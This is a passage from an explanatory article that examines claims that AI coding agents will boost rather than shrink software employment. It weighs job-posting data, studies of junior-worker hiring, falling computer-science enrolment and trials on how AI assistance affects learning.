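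But customers respond to the total price, and programming is only part of it. Suppose the owner of the online shop pays $1,000 for a new feature, of which $600 is for programming. If agents halve the programming cost, the price falls to $700. That 30 percent discount would have to double the number of orders to keep the same programmers busy. Karpathy knew that his argument depended on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. He said on the podcast that whether a profession grows or shrinks has to do with this "demand elasticity", but he gave no estimate for software.

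The history of bank tellers is also less encouraging than he made it sound. 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* credits the story to the economist James Bessen. According to Bessen, the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. Together, these figures imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in cities. The cause of the branch growth is also disputed, because lawmakers were lifting restrictions on where banks could open branches during the same period. Teller employment fell steeply later, when customers began to bank on their phones and no longer had a reason to visit a branch. Cash machines had taken over just one of the teller's tasks. Agents in 2026 were more like cash machines, since somebody still had to decide what to build and check the result.

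### Job postings fell before ChatGPT

Recent job postings seem to fit Karpathy's optimism. In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site, reported that US postings for software developers had risen almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings overall had fallen 7 percent. But the rise started from a very low point, and software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

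The earlier collapse in software job postings had little to do with AI at first. Postings peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), a blog post based on Indeed's daily figures. By the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, nine months later, they had already dropped 39 percent, more than half of the eventual fall.

Pallás lists several other causes. Two weeks after the peak, the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which rose from near zero to more than 5 percent in about a year and a half. Software projects cost money before they earn any, so companies cancel projects when borrowing is expensive. Many companies had also overhired in 2021. From 2022 until July 2025, a tax rule made US companies spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once.

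If high interest rates and the tax rule helped push job postings down, then lower rates and the end of the rule probably helped postings recover, and agents explain less of the recovery. The recovery also began in the spring of 2025, well before Karpathy's turning point.

Openings at technology companies gave less reason for optimism. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that engineering openings at more than 9,000 such companies grew by 15 percent in 2025 but by only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. Since January 2024, openings had risen 44 percent while hiring had fallen 17 percent. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky thinks the gap between openings and hiring means good engineers are harder to hire. Another possible explanation is that employers never meant to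 fill some of the openings. Pallás cites an estimate by the recruiting software company Greenhouse that this was true of 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform.

### Beginners lost the most

People who already had jobs mostly kept them. US employment in computer systems design, the industry that includes many software firms, peaked at 2.48 million in March 2023 and was 5 percent lower in September 2026, according to Pallás. That figure includes office staff at those firms but excludes programmers at banks. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that employment of software developers across all industries had kept growing since 2023.

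The same study, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (2026), found that the share of developer postings open to people with at most two years' experience fell from 19.3 percent in early 2022 to 14.1 percent in early 2026, while the share requiring at least ten years rose from 10.7 to 15.9 percent. Median advertised pay for senior developers rose from $137,000 to $173,000, which is consistent with Karpathy's view that expertise would be worth more. But postings for the most experienced developers had overtaken those for beginners by early 2023, long before agents could do a junior developer's work. Senior roles also made up 71 percent of the recovery in postings on Indeed between May 2025 and May 2026.

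The most detailed evidence on age comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and programming ranks high. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, while experienced workers had no such gap.

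The timing of the shortfall doesn't suggest a sudden change in December 2025. The shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it had grown by nearly half a percentage point a month since ChatGPT's release. Over the next 11 months it grew by about 0.4 points a month. If agents had suddenly made juniors unnecessary that winter, it should have grown faster. This isn't strong evidence, because employers take time to change their hiring plans and the figures include many jobs besides programming.

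### Was it AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause, but they did weaken several rival explanations. Their results barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or when they left out computer occupations, which counts against overhiring and the tax rule as the main causes.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates shrank the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from about 18 points to 9. The data cannot show whether the cause is AI, which is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, or something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

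A general hiring slowdown can also look as if employers are targeting juniors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises this objection. Suppose a company employs 40 people aged 22 to 25, and each year ten of them turn 26 and it hires ten more. If it halves its hiring, the group shrinks by a quarter, to 30, in two years, even though the company didn't single out juniors. The older staff stay, so their numbers hardly change.

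Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier slumps. In government data, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell this time by about 16 percent relative to older workers and other industries. It fell by 15 to 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when language models were not a cause. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier slumps, but apparently not this time.

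Studies of individual companies disagree as well. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, one from Denmark that found no such effect, and one that linked GitHub Copilot to more hiring of entry-level engineers. The gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

Companies mainly hired fewer newcomers, and layoffs were a minor part of the change. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million US job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That count relies on the reasons employers gave, and executives who hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, told Lichtenberg there was "definitely some truth" in that suspicion, though she doubted that overhiring could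 explain a decline that also reached paralegals and marketing assistants. In the ADP data, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least.

### Fewer computing students

US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6 percent. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which uses a panel of institutions and will be revised in January.

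A fall of 12 percent in the total can hide a much bigger one among newcomers. If a department has four classes of 100 students and only the entering class shrinks, that class has to drop to 52 before the total falls by 12 percent. Real departments are messier, because students also change subjects later. Still, at Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 seniors but only 34 juniors were majoring in computer science in October, MarketWatch (2026) reported. Those juniors had to choose by the spring of 2026, just after Karpathy's post. (It is one small college, so the timing may be a coincidence.)

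Nationally, the decline had already started by autumn 2025, when computing enrolment at four-year institutions fell 8.1 percent, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the organisation's research director linked the fall to AI, but also to a drop in international students. Some departments had also grown quickly before they shrank. The University of Tennessee had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015 and 672 in 2024. In 2025 it had 555, still nearly twice the 2015 number.

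Enrolment therefore reflects what students expect from the job market, and they may be wrong. It affects employers years later, because someone who avoided computing in 2026 would have graduated around 2030. A shortage of juniors could appear just as companies want to hire them again.

### Who learns from the bug?

Companies used to give beginners bugs like the missing product in the online shop. A beginner would learn from the failed test why dropping a remainder causes trouble, but nobody learns that when an agent fixes the bug.

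A single company has good reasons not to train juniors. Training takes a senior's time, and the junior may then leave for a competitor. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the start-up Wabi, told Platformer that she no longer hired junior engineers. But if every company relies on the others to train people, experienced engineers will eventually run short. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes an early warning sign in South Korea, where leading technology companies that had long recruited beginners in yearly cohorts switched to hiring experienced people. Only 4.4 percent of IT postings there were for entry-level jobs. The collapse in entry-level hiring was under way by 2024, so it cannot be due to the agents of late 2025.

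Experienced programmers can lose skills too. Karpathy said in his January 2026 notes that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading. According to The Decoder, he was not very worried, because he thought writing and reviewing code were different abilities, so a person could still judge code they would struggle to write. But Karpathy had written code for about 20 years before he stopped, so his experience doesn't show that someone who never wrote much code would learn to review it.

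A randomised trial published in January 2026 suggests that they might not. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had used it averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, which reviewers of agents' code have to do. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

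The trial tested people shortly after a single session, so it doesn't show what happens over a year on the job. It also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. An agent leaves the person even less to do, so its effect on learning could well be worse.

Participants who had the assistant write everything learned little, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had produced, did much better. A larger experiment with high-school mathematics in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, had similar results. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower once they lost access to it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

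Karpathy's hopes for teaching rest on this second kind of use. He told Guo that he no longer needed to explain microGPT to people, because an agent that understood the program could explain it to each of them with "infinite patience". That may work well for someone who wants to learn, but a junior programmer with a feature due on Friday has good reason to ask for the code instead. Few employers would pay for the time it takes to rebuild a program by hand, as Karpathy advised nanochat's students to do.
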